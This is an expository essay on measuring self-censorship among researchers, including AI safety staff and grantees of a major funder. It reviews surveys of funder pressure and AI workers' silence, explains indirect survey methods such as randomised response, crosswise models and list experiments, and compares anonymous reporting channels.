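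In the hypothetical field of 200 researchers, 120 had a criticism of the funder, and 40 of them kept quiet from fear. Suppose that only 15 of those 40 answer a survey, while 60 of the other 80 do. Even if everyone who answers is honest, the survey result will be a withheld-criticism rate of 15/75, or 20%, when the true rate is 40/120, or 33%.

### Why the figures differ between surveys

McCrabb and colleagues compared their 18% with earlier results. In a 2006 survey of Australian public health researchers, 21% said that a government funder had suppressed their research in the previous five and a half years, mostly by blocking reports, delaying them or asking for a "sanitised" version. In a survey of Canadian federal government scientists, 24% said that someone had asked them to leave findings out of a report in the previous five years, and 37% said that someone had prevented them from answering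 media enquiries about their own field.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Australian and Canadian figures cover everything a person worked on for about five years, while the 18% concerns a single trial. Someone who finished six projects in that time, with an independent 18% chance of pressure on each, would have a 70% chance of at least one incident. Conversely, a 21% chance of at least one incident over six projects implies a risk of only about 4% per project. Pressure on each piece of work may therefore have been much more common in the trials than in the earlier Australian survey. Part of the difference could come from the questions, since "a little" reluctance was enough to count in the trials.

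Reported suppression also varies by type of employer. In another Australian survey, of ecologists and conservation scientists, 34% of those in government and 30% of those in industry reported suppression, compared with 5% of those in universities. An AI safety survey that mixed company staff with university researchers could produce almost any average between such figures, depending on how many of each replied.

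A Norwegian survey appears to contradict all of this. Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues (2021) emailed a questionnaire to 31,206 people, nearly the country's entire research community, and 23% completed it. Their paper, *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, reports that 95% said they had not experienced pressure from funders or other interested parties to alter a study.

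The Norwegian survey asked whether respondents had themselves changed the design, methods or results of a study in response to pressure from a funder during the last three years. A researcher who came under heavy pressure and refused would answer no. The 4% who said yes were also admitting to something that 94% of respondents considered quite or very problematic, whereas McCrabb and colleagues asked people to report somebody else's bad behaviour. Few of the Norwegians may have had a demanding funder. Kaiser and colleagues point out that 78% of them worked at universities or colleges, where dependence on outside money may have been low.

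Another of the Norwegian questions comes closer to self-censorship. About 5% of respondents admitted that they had not reported a serious breach of research ethics. That percentage is based on all respondents, including any who never saw a breach. If 10% had seen one, nearly half of those witnesses kept quiet. The survey also didn't ask why they kept quiet, and some may have lacked proof or left the reporting to a colleague.

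### Academics under political pressure

The recent American surveys ask about avoidance more directly, because many academics there fear losing grants or breaking new laws. By late 2025, 21 states had passed laws restricting how universities teach subjects such as race and gender. Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield (2026), in *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, analysed 4,003 responses to a national survey by the research organisation Ithaka S+R. Twenty per cent of respondents, and 29% of those in states with the restrictive laws, said they had avoided certain research topics in the past five years because of changes in state law or policy.

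The wording is good because it names an action, a cause and a period, and because it separates avoidance from the statement that state laws limit the respondent's ability to do research. In the states with restrictive laws, 48% agreed that the laws limited their academic freedom as researchers, many more than had changed their own plans. Asking only whether people felt restricted would have suggested much more avoidance than asking what they had avoided.

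Ithaka S+R also reports that 66% of respondents at public institutions in those states had been affected. But this figure counts anyone who agreed with at least one of four statements, two of which were about applying for jobs elsewhere. It is therefore not a rate of self-censorship, though combining answers this way is reasonable for describing the overall effect of a law.

The sample is the weak point. Ithaka S+R bought 225,663 email addresses from a company that had compiled them mainly from lists of university teachers, and under 3% of the people replied. The questionnaire covered collaboration, motivation and support as well as academic freedom, so some people would have opened it without having a political complaint. With so few replies, however, nobody can say how typical they were. The non-response bounds are almost useless:

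| Survey | What a yes meant | Period | Response rate | Said yes | Non-response bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCrabb and colleagues | The funder applied pressure over one trial | That trial | 50% | 18% | 9–59% |
| Australian public health researchers | A government funder suppressed their work | 5.5 years | 46% | 21% | 10–64% |
| Kaiser and colleagues | They changed a study under pressure | 3 years | 23% | 4% | 1–78% |
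| Ithaka S+R | They avoided topics because of state law or policy | 5 years | 3% | 20% | 0–99% |

The largest samples have the widest bounds. The Norwegian figure is based on 7,000 answers, which gives it a margin of about half a percentage point for the people who replied, but those people may not be typical of the 24,000 who did not.

Comparisons between groups can be informative even when the sample is poor. In the Ithaka S+R survey, the odds that education researchers had avoided topics were more than twice those of social scientists, while the odds for mathematicians were about a third of those of social scientists. This is roughly what one would expect if laws about race and gender were causing the avoidance. A sample of people who like to complain would raise the overall figure but would not obviously produce this pattern. One could similarly check whether AI safety researchers avoid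 a funder's favourite projects more than they avoid unrelated subjects.

Comparing states also helps to estimate how much the restrictive laws contributed. If half the respondents worked in states with those laws, where 29% had avoided topics, an overall rate of 20% would mean that 11% of those in other states had avoided topics too. Some of them may have moved between states, or feared laws that had not yet passed. If researchers in the two groups of states were otherwise alike, the restrictive laws would account for about 18 of the 29 percentage points.

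Federal policy seems to have had a larger effect. Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson asked 280 scientists at 131 universities what they had done since January 2025 out of concern for their work or careers (*US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, Techdirt, 2026, first published in The Conversation). More than a third had abandoned plans for at least one research topic, almost half had reframed a topic, and 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said in public. SciOPS, the Arizona State University project that ran the survey, reports that 55% had edited keywords in their research proposals.

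The question included the reason for each action, so it separates fear from lack of interest better than most. But the actions differ greatly in seriousness. A biologist who removes the word "diversity" from a proposal may still do exactly the same research, while one who abandons the topic will not. Warnings to students can also spread self-censorship, because a young researcher may learn to keep quiet from a cautious supervisor without ever dealing with the funder.

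The scientists were a random sample from a standing panel, which SciOPS describes as thousands of researchers in universities, industry and government. SciOPS calls the survey nationally representative, but people who join a panel for communicating science to the public may be more outspoken than their colleagues, or follow politics more closely. With 280 answers, each percentage has a margin of error of up to six points.

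In a poll of 760 political scientists by the research group Bright Line Watch, the rate of self-censorship depended heavily on the activity in question. According to Times Higher Education, nearly two-thirds said in April 2025 that they were refraining from some activity, mainly because of politics beyond the campus. More than half were avoiding social media and other public communication, but only a fifth were avoiding research topics.

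### The 82% of AI workers who stayed silent

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing company, in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned a fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% a fear of losing shares in their company.

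The headline is about safety, but the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns. An engineer who kept quiet about doubting a sales forecast for a chatbot's accuracy would be counted along with one who kept quiet about thinking a model could help terrorists. Combining the three subjects can produce a much higher figure than any one of them alone. If 30% of workers had kept quiet about safety, 50% about capability and 55% about accuracy, and the three were independent, 84% would have kept quiet about at least one. In reality, the three groups would overlap more and the total would be lower, but the 82% figure could still be correct even if most AI workers had never withheld a safety concern.

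The question also sets no time period, so a respondent could answer yes because of one uncomfortable meeting several years ago. An employee who says nothing in a meeting may also write to the manager an hour later. The silence is still evidence about the meeting, but the company would have heard the concern.

The sample is harder still to interpret. "AI workers" could mean researchers at Anthropic or people who add chatbots to shopping websites, and their reasons for silence would have little in common. Nobody has a staff list for the whole industry, so no agency could draw a random sample. The replies must have come from people Movchan could reach who agreed to take part, and an invitation that mentions safety and silence would appeal most to people with relevant experiences to report. A marketing agency also gains more publicity from a surprising result than from one like "30% of AI workers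 have sometimes kept quiet".

The 82% figure could still be correct, but it should not be used as an estimate of self-censorship among AI safety researchers, most obviously because it doesn't describe them. Fear of blacklisting and fear of losing shares are still plausible reasons for silence, and a survey of company safety staff should offer both as answers.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, is running a more careful survey. It invites staff at six companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta) to answer anonymously about the concerns they could raise and what stops them. Coventry University's ethics board approved the questions. AIWI keeps out impostors partly through how it recruits people and partly by asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer.

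Such a survey can reach people who would never reply to their employer, but it has weaknesses. Every question is optional, including where the respondent works, so AIWI may be unable to tell which company a complaint is about. The response rate will also be hard to calculate, because nobody knows how many employees saw the invitation. And AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, then explains there that it checks metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but people afraid of being identified will want to know what each one covers.

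### When the funder asks

In 2023, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, wanted to invite proposals for research that would measure what AI language models could do in the real world. Better measurements might help people prepare for advanced AI, but they might also speed up its development by attracting investment. The grantmaker was worried about the unilateralist's curse and decided to ask whether others thought the plan was harmful.

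The survey went to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for years on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They came from universities, AI companies and policy work, and represented different schools of thought. Thirty replied. Eleven were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Nobody chose "negative".

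This survey was a good check on the plan. It had a known list, a response rate of 64% and a neutral option, and it asked people to suggest anyone the list had missed. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the plan, the opponents would have been 18 out of 47, or 38%. A majority could have opposed it only if at least six of the 29 people who gave other answers had also hidden their opposition.

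These answers are much weaker evidence that people in the field speak freely to their funder. The sender could influence grants and said at the start of the email that they wanted to launch the project and thought its benefits outweighed its harms. The grantmaker knew who had written each answer and later asked for permission to publish some of them. A respondent who ran a nonprofit might have been more willing to write "lean positive" than to tell a major funder that its new programme was dangerous.

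An earlier question in the same survey asked for people's instinctive reaction, before they thought hard about the plan or deferred to others. Only 16 of the 30 liked the plan instinctively, and 11 felt torn, but 25 were positive or leaning positive overall. Some of those who felt torn may have found the case convincing once they thought it through, or they may have given the grantmaker the benefit of the doubt. At least some respondents were frank. One who answered "no idea" agreed to publish a comment warning that such tests could provide a false sense of security.

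Who asks the questions also affects whether outsiders believe the result. AI Impacts, a research group with funding from Effective Altruism Funds, surveyed AI researchers about the dangers of AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some critics suggested this funding had influenced how the group framed its questions on existential risk. A funder that surveyed its own grantees and found no self-censorship would face similar doubts, even if the finding were true.

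An independent university team would be a better choice to run the survey, and the funder could help by promising in advance never to see individual answers. The team could also measure the effect of who is asking. It would split the list at random, invite one half in the funder's name and the other half in the university's, ask both the same questions, and compare the results. If 10% of critics who got the funder's version admitted to withholding a criticism, and 25% of those who got the university's version did, the 15-point difference would suggest how much the funder's name discourages honest answers. The difference could also arise because the funder's name changed who replied, so the team would need to compare response rates too.

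The 25% could still be too low, because some respondents will not trust the university with answers that might damage them. For this reason, researchers have developed questions that hide each person's answer even from the people running the survey.

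## Survey methods that hide individual answers

An indirect question mixes the sensitive answer with a chance event or with harmless facts about the respondent. Nobody who reads one reply can tell what the respondent did, but the survey team can estimate how many people in the group did it. The main drawback is that the mixing adds random error.

The examples below all use one sensitive statement: "Since January 2025, I have withheld a serious criticism of the funder because I feared that somebody would lose money, work or access." Suppose 300 researchers have already said they hold such a criticism, and 90 of them have withheld it. The withheld-criticism rate is then 30%, and each method is meant to estimate that figure.

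### Randomised response

The oldest of these methods is randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965. Each researcher draws a card from an ordinary pack and shows it to nobody. Those who draw a heart, diamond or club say whether the sensitive statement is true of them, and those who draw a spade say whether its opposite, "I have not withheld such a criticism", is true. The survey team sees only "true" or "false".

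Of the 90 people who withheld a criticism, about 67.5 will get the sensitive statement and answer "true". Of the other 210, about 52.5 will draw a spade and also answer "true". That makes 120 out of 300, or 40%. The team can work backwards from this share, λ, because it knows that the chance p of getting the sensitive statement is 0.75. If π is the true rate,

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π), so π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

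Here, π = (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.30.

The variance of this estimate is λ(1 − λ) / [n(2p − 1)²], where n is the number of respondents. With 300 respondents, the variance is 0.0032, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A direct question has a variance of π(1 − π)/n and a margin of about 5 points.

The team can get a more precise estimate by giving up some privacy. With p = 0.75, a person who answers "true" has a 56% chance of having withheld a criticism, compared with 30% for the group as a whole. Raising p to 0.9 cuts the margin of error to 7 points but raises that person's chance to 79%. Lowering p to 0.6 reduces the chance to 39% but widens the margin to 28 points.

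Randomised response also works badly when people cheat. Suppose 30 of the 90 ignore their card and always answer "false". If the same 30 lied in answer to a direct question, the estimate would be 20%. The card method gives only 15%, because its formula allows for even people with nothing to hide answering "true" a quarter of the time. Someone who always answers "false" therefore lowers the estimate more than a person with nothing to hide who follows the card.

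### The crosswise model

The crosswise model, which Yu, Tian and Tang introduced in 2008, does without the cards. It pairs the sensitive statement with a harmless one whose frequency the team knows, such as "My mother was born in October, November or December". Respondents then choose between two answers:

- Both statements are true, or neither is.
- Exactly one of the statements is true.

About a quarter of mothers were born in those months, so p is now 0.25. Of the 90 people who withheld a criticism, about 22.5 will choose the first answer, and so will about 157.5 of the other 210. The total is 180, or 60%. The formula is the same as for randomised response, with λ as the share who choose the first answer: (0.60 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.5 − 1) = 0.30. The variance is also the same, so the margin is again 11 points.

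The advantage of the crosswise model is that neither answer looks like an admission of self-censorship. Atsusaka and Stevenson (2021), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, point out that respondents therefore have no obviously safe answer to choose.

Some respondents still seem to prefer one answer. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, 2024) had to allow for people who chose "one" regardless of the truth in surveys of elite athletes about doping. A study can detect this by giving a random half of the sample a harmless statement true of 25% of people and the other half a statement true of 75%. If everybody follows the instructions, the shares choosing "one" in the two halves add up to 100%. If 10% always choose "one", the shares in the funder example would be 46% and 64%, which add up to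 110%, and the extra ten points equal the share of people who always choose "one".

The protection disappears if anyone reading the answers knows the harmless fact. In a small field, colleagues and grantmakers may know a researcher's birthday, so using a parent's birthday is safer.

### The list experiment

In a list experiment, which Judith Droitcour Miller proposed in her 1984 dissertation, respondents report only how many statements on a list apply to them. A random half of the researchers would see four harmless statements:

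- I usually drink coffee in the morning.
- I own a bicycle.
- I have been to Japan.
- I can play a musical instrument.

Half the respondents would see four statements, and the other half would see the same four plus the statement about withholding criticism. The estimated share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies is the average number of statements that apply in the long list minus the average in the short one. If those averages are 2.2 and 1.9, the estimate is 30%. Its variance is s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀, where s is the standard deviation of the counts in each half and n is the number of people in it. With a standard deviation of 1 and 150 people in each half, the 95% margin of error is 23 percentage points.

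The margin is so wide because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement, and the statements about coffee and bicycles account for most of the variation in that half's counts. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor 2020), for example, prints the counts from a Kenyan survey after the 2007 election. They imply that 20% of people received money from a party or politician and 23% voted for one because of such money, though more people can hardly have sold their votes than were paid. Each comparison used about 1,200 people, but the margins were still roughly ten points, so chance could easily have produced this discrepancy. The survey did reveal that some people concealed voting because of the money, since the list produced a much higher estimate than a direct question. For receiving money, the two methods produced about the same estimate.

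A list protects people less if their count is very high or very low. Twenty of the Kenyans who saw a long list said that all five statements applied to them, which revealed their answer to the sensitive one. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys* criticises an earlier Chinese study partly for this reason. That study found no hidden opposition to the Communist Party, but an outsider could also check whether one of its harmless statements, about attending a sports match every week, was true of a respondent.

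Good design can reduce the error. Miller suggested giving everyone two lists of different harmless statements and adding the sensitive statement to only one list. This roughly halves the variance, which would cut the margin of error for 300 people from 23 points to 16. Choosing harmless statements that seldom apply to the same person also helps, because the counts then vary less. Another design is to ask everyone directly and use the list only for those who deny withholding anything. According to Blair and colleagues, this cut the variance by 12–50% in earlier applications.

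### What the protection costs in a small field

The table compares the methods for a true rate of 30%.

| Method | Variance | 95% margin with 300 people | People needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | π(1 − π)/n | 5 points | 320 |
| Randomised response, p = 0.75 | λ(1 − λ)/[n(2p − 1)²] | 11 points | 1,480 |
| Crosswise model, p = 0.25 | λ(1 − λ)/[n(2p − 1)²] | 11 points | 1,480 |
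| List experiment, standard deviation 1 | 4/n | 23 points | 6,150 |

AI safety has at most a few thousand people. Suppose it has 3,000, half of them answer a survey, and 60% of those hold a serious criticism of the funder. The question about withholding would then apply to 900 people. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points for a direct question, 6 for the crosswise model and 13 for a single-list experiment. To get the margin down to 5 points, a list experiment would need more critics than the whole field has researchers.

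The crosswise model would be imprecise even if the survey reached everybody. Suppose the 300 critics in the example were the only ones in the field and all of them answered honestly. A direct question would give the exact rate, but the crosswise model would still have a margin of error of about 10 points, because nobody would know exactly how many of the critics' mothers were born in the last three months of the year.

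The example also assumes that people will openly admit to holding a criticism. If that is risky too, the survey has to ask two crosswise questions, one about holding a criticism and one about withholding it, and divide the second estimate by the first. If 60% of 300 researchers hold a criticism and 20% of the 300 have withheld one, the withheld-criticism rate is 33%, but the margin of error grows to about 19 points. It would usually be better to ask directly whether people hold a criticism and protect only the answer about fear.

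Comparisons between groups need even more people. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 people has a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference exceeds 20 percentage points. A study of AI safety researchers could not use a list experiment to show that Coefficient Giving's grantees withhold more criticism than other researchers unless the gap was very large.

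Indirect questions also do nothing to reduce non-response bias, however well they protect the people who answer.

### How careless answers create false positives

The crosswise question is harder to follow than an ordinary one, and some people pick an answer at random. Suppose the true rate is only 5%, and 100 of 1,000 respondents answer at random. About 652 of the 900 careful respondents will say "both or neither", along with about 50 of the other 100. From that total of just over 70%, the formula gives an estimated rate of 9.5%, nearly double the true rate.

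If a share γ of respondents answer at random, they add γ(0.5 − π) to the estimate, where π is the true rate. This pulls the estimate towards 50%, which is most a problem for rare behaviour, and makes different organisations look more alike. Suppose researchers withheld 33% of their criticisms of a funder and 10% of those of a comparison organisation. If 10% of respondents answered at random, the survey would give about 35% and 14%, shrinking the gap from 23 points to 21.

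For years, researchers tested indirect questions mainly by checking whether they gave higher figures than direct ones. People tend to hide embarrassing behaviour, so a higher figure seemed more accurate. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) showed why this was a poor test in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*. Their survey of 1,685 members of a German online panel included questions on whether respondents had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Almost everyone's true answer to both was no. A random third of respondents answered directly, and the rest answered crosswise questions.

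The direct questions gave rates of about zero, but the crosswise model gave 8% for a donated organ and 5% for Chagas disease. Its rate of heavy drinking was also 12 points higher than the direct question's, which earlier researchers would have taken as a success. By the random-answering formula, the two false rates could have arisen if 16% and 10% of people, respectively, had answered at random. Höglinger and Diekmann could not trace the false rates to a single cause, but they suspected that some people had rushed through the instructions and that some harmless questions did not have the expected frequencies.

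They also checked individual answers about the German university entrance qualification against what panel members had reported before. About 7% of those without the trait in question came out as having it. The overall rate still looked right because errors in the opposite direction cancelled these out, so a test that compares only totals could have missed the problem. This is a reason for caution about a more favourable test that Atsusaka and Stevenson describe, in which randomised response came closer than list experiments to the official results of an abortion referendum.

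Atsusaka and Stevenson proposed a correction based on an extra crosswise question whose sensitive statement is true of nobody. An AI safety survey might use "A funder has had me arrested for publishing a paper". With p = 0.25, 75% of careful respondents should answer "both or neither". If only 72.5% of all respondents do, the share of careful respondents is (0.725 − 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.25), or 90%. The team can then correct an estimate of 9.5% to 5%.

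The correction assumes that people are equally careless on both questions, and it needs a large sample. With 300 respondents, the estimate that 90% were careful would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Within that range, a crosswise estimate of 32% could correspond to a true rate between about 24% and 32%, before allowing for the crosswise estimate's own sampling error.

Sayed and colleagues developed a more precise check. Their surveys asked athletes to memorise one of five numbers and then say whether it appeared in a second set. In the check, either all or none of the numbers reappeared. The other statement was "I am a licensed/accredited athlete", which should have been true of everyone, so the researchers knew each person's correct answer. If 5% of people get such a question wrong, about 10% are probably answering at random, because half of random answers are correct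 by luck. With 300 respondents, the margin of error on that 10% is only about 5 percentage points.

The check still depends on people knowing the facts. Some athletes did not realise they had a licence, because their sports association had arranged it. For a survey of people who have published on AI safety, "I have been an author of at least one paper" should be a safer statement to use. Sayed and colleagues also tried giving less weight to people who finished the survey very quickly. This needs no extra question, but it would also give less weight to people who read fast.

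### Trials on academics

These questions may confuse even AI safety researchers, who are used to probability. In *Handle with Care*, Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2020) report discouraging results from a survey that tried the methods on 15,972 academics in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. They randomly divided the respondents into groups and asked about two kinds of misconduct.

| Conduct | Direct question | List experiment | Crosswise model |
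|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted the same results to two or more journals without saying so | 3.0% | 2.2% | −7.1% |
| Manipulated data to confirm a research question | 1.5% | −3.3% | 9.0% |

A negative share is impossible, but chance could explain the list's −3.3%, which has a margin of error of about 4 points even with more than 3,600 respondents. Chance is a poor explanation for the crosswise model's −7.1%, which has a margin of 5 points. The 9.0% for data manipulation does not necessarily show that the method worked, because if the direct figure of 1.5% was correct, about 15% of people answering at random would have produced it.

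The estimate for the question about journals fell below zero, which random answers can't cause, so something else must have gone wrong. In early interviews, questions about birthdays had made academics suspicious, so Jerke and colleagues instead used a harmless statement about attending more than four conferences in the past year. They estimated from a separate random group that this was true of about a third. Because this rate is so close to 50%, an error of one percentage point in it moves the final estimate by about three points. Some respondents may also have preferred the "both or neither" answer. Jerke and colleagues advised researchers to avoid both methods, or at least to use them with care.

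Their survey was about misconduct, which is rare and embarrassing. About 95% of respondents said they would feel uncomfortable admitting to data manipulation, and about two-thirds said this about submitting the same results to several journals. Withholding criticism may be more common and less shameful, and both differences would make an indirect question work better. Using a birthday whose frequency is reliably known would also remove one source of error, though the team would have to explain why it was asking about birthdays.

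Two surveys that come closer to the subject asked scholars who study China directly about self-censorship. *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019) reports answers from 562 social scientists outside mainland China. Because of political sensitivity, 15.5% had dropped a project and 23.7% had shifted one towards something less sensitive. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10.5% of 362 China scholars surveyed in Japan had abandoned a project or publication for the same reason.

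These scholars evidently admitted to some self-censorship without special protection. A list experiment might have added little. With 562 people and a standard deviation of 1, its margin of error would have been about 16.5 points, so the team could not have distinguished a rate of 15.5% from zero. The crosswise model would have had a margin of about 8 points, compared with 3 for the direct question.

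Greitens and Truex also asked whether people knew others in the field who had dropped a project, and 33% did. Asking about colleagues also spares people from admitting what they did themselves, but the figure could be higher even if everyone told the truth about themselves. If 15.5% of scholars had dropped a project, someone who knew the history of three colleagues would have a 40% chance of knowing at least one who had. Several people may also have been thinking of the same colleague.

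The larger gap was between what respondents reported about themselves and what they thought of their field. In the same survey, 70% agreed that self-censorship was a problem in the study of China. Some respondents may have hidden their own behaviour. But many said they kept quiet to protect Chinese colleagues and informants, and may not have regarded this as self-censorship. An indirect question would help only with respondents who were hiding their behaviour, because the others needed a clearer definition of self-censorship.

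### How much people usually hide

An indirect question is worth its extra error only if people would give misleading answers to a direct one. Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment conducted up to 2017 and found 487. For 264 of these, they could compare the list estimate with a direct estimate on a topic where the original researchers had expected dishonest answers. They calculated sensitivity bias by subtracting the list estimate from the direct estimate, so a negative value means that people under-reported something when asked directly. The averages below include corrections from *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*.

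| Topic | Experiments | Average bias in direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 21 | +14 points |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | 13 | −8 points |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8 points |
| Voting in an election | 10 | +7 points |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +4 points |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 point |
| All topics where researchers expected over-reporting | 68 | +12 points |
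| All topics where researchers expected under-reporting | 196 | −3.5 points |

The figures for voting and for both kinds of prejudice could be due to chance. Biases also differ a good deal between studies of the same topic. A new study of opposition to authoritarian regimes would have about an even chance of finding a bias outside −16 points to zero.

These averages depend on the list experiments having worked. Of the 166 experiments that Blair and colleagues could check, 160 passed a test of whether adding the sensitive statement had changed answers to the others. But researchers may have left failed experiments unpublished, and those might have done worse on the test.

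*A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, a later review by Schnell and Thomas, compared 141 crosswise estimates with direct ones and found a similar average difference of 4.9 points. This figure is harder to interpret because, if the true rates were around 10%, random answers from 12% of respondents would produce a difference of that size even if everyone had answered the direct question truthfully. Atsusaka and Stevenson reanalysed 49 published crosswise estimates and concluded that many would differ reliably from direct estimates only if fewer than 20% of respondents were inattentive.

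Averages from studies of politics or drug use can't settle how much AI safety researchers would hide. Blair and colleagues argue that sensitivity bias arises only when respondents have a person or organisation in mind, think it could learn or infer their answer, think it prefers a particular answer, and expect a bad consequence if they don't give that answer. All four could easily be true of a grantee answering a survey run by the funder. If a university runs the survey and never shares individual replies, the grantee may not believe the funder could find out, and a direct question may work well.

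Opposition to authoritarian regimes is probably the closest comparison in the table, because people hide it from someone with power over them. A funder can take away a grant but can't imprison anyone, so a bias of 8 points seems a cautious guess for an independent survey. The average of 3.5 points may be closer for researchers with other sources of money. Some researchers who dislike the funder may also exaggerate by claiming to have been silenced. If enough of them did, the direct figure might look accurate even though individual answers were not.

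### Choosing between direct and indirect questions

A direct question has a larger bias but a smaller random error. An indirect question will usually come closer to the truth if

b² > V₁ − V₀ + c²,

where b is the expected bias of the direct question, V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the indirect and direct questions, and c is any bias in the indirect question, for example from careless answers. The table shows how large b must be when the true rate is 30%. The number of respondents means people who hold a criticism, not everyone who opens the survey.

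| Respondents | Crosswise, everyone careful | Crosswise, 20% answer at random | List experiment | Two lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 points | 10 points | 19 points | 13 points |
| 300 | 5 points | 6 points | 11 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 5 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| 2,000 | 2 points | 4 points | 4 points | 3 points |

The *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* give similar thresholds for single lists, 5.6 points with 1,000 people and 3.9 with 2,000. Many researchers have ignored this trade-off. In 98 of the 264 experiments that Blair and colleagues reviewed, a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

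With 300 critics and an expected bias of 3.5 points in direct answers, the direct question is better. Its typical error would be about 4 points, compared with 6 for a crosswise question that 10% of people answer at random. If the expected bias is 8 points, the crosswise question is better, with a typical error of 6 points compared with about 8 for the direct question. A single list would not be the best choice in either case.

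When the bias is uncertain, the team should average its possible squares rather than the biases themselves, because large biases add most to the mean squared error. Suppose the bias from researchers hiding their views is equally likely to be 0 or 15 points. The average bias is 7.5 points, but the team should compare the table with the square root of (0² + 15²)/2, or about 10.6 points. A bias of that size would justify a crosswise question with 300 critics, or even 100, but a single list would still need more than 300.

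By these thresholds, a direct question from a team that respondents trust is the better choice for most surveys of AI safety. A crosswise question is worth using with at least 300 critics and an expected bias above about 6 points, provided the survey also checks for careless answers. A team might still use one with a smaller group, and accept a wider margin of error to protect respondents, if a leaked answer could get somebody fired.

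## Anonymous channels and how well they protect people

Survey questions can estimate how many researchers withhold a criticism, but they rarely reveal what the criticism is. Learning that requires letting researchers explain it anonymously in their own words. Their accounts can uncover problems that nobody thought to ask about, but a paragraph about a grant reveals far more about its author than a yes-or-no answer does.

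Most anonymous channels hide the author from some people and not from others:

| Channel | Who may know the author | What the funder or company sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantee survey run by an outside organisation | The organisation running it | Combined ratings and unsigned comments | Whatever the funder publishes |
| Anonymous forum account | The site's administrators | The full text | The full text |
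| Collected interviews | The interviewer | Selected quotations | Selected quotations |
| Company reporting line | Possibly nobody | The full report | Usually nothing |
| Government reporting tool | Possibly nobody | Whatever investigators reveal | Usually nothing |

### Surveys that funders commission

Foundations can pay an outsider to collect candid opinions about them. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a US nonprofit, sends a confidential online survey to a foundation's grantees for its *Grantee Perception Report* and compares the results with those of other funders. The Hewlett Foundation, which has used the service since 2003, receives ratings and written answers on questions such as how well it knows its grantees' fields, but not the respondents' names. The Packard Foundation's *2025 Grantee Perception Report*, its tenth since 2002, explains that the Center combines answers to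 protect grantees. Confidentiality is weaker protection than anonymity, because the Center may know who wrote an answer even if it never tells the foundation.

These surveys go to a known list of grantees, so the response rate can be calculated. In 2025, 79 grantees of the Overdeck Family Foundation took part, 64% of those invited, so the non-response bounds on any percentage would be 36 points apart. The Center also offers a companion survey of applicants the funder turned down, which would help a study of selection. But the respondents are organisations, and a director's answer may not reflect what the staff think.

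Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a report of this kind, but others could survey researchers without waiting for the field's dominant funder to commission one. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *The Grantee Voice* describes a panel of 300 nonprofit leaders who agreed in 2012 to answer short surveys about their experiences with foundations. The Center kept this work separate from its surveys for individual funders. A similar panel of AI safety researchers could comment on every large funder, including those that would prefer not to ask for feedback.

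### Forum accounts and interviews

Anyone can open an account under an invented name on the forums where AI safety researchers discuss their work. In 2023, an account called Omega published long critiques of Redwood Research and of Conjecture, an AI safety company, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers don't need to know who wrote a critique to judge its arguments about published research, but they can't check its claims about private conversations in the same way.

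An interviewer can at least confirm that a source works where they claim to. AIWI, a whistleblower nonprofit, has interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies and collected unsigned survey answers. On its *AI Companies* page, AIWI reports that a large share of those interviewed did not know about their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. One survey respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about it, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it. At least one former insider said that managers automatically found out when somebody took the training on how to report.

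AIWI gives no numbers for these findings, and it chose the quotations for a campaign to make companies publish their policies. They are still useful to survey designers. For example, a survey that listed only dismissal and lost shares as feared penalties would miss people who expect to be quietly left out of good projects.

Journalists collect anonymous testimony too. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous to release'* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Two dozen people would be about 0.5% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees even if all of them worked there. They may have described their colleagues' views accurately, but Axios did not select them at random.

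### Reporting lines for company staff

AI companies run internal lines for staff to report safety problems. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, scored nine companies' reporting policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and none of the other five averaged above 1.0.

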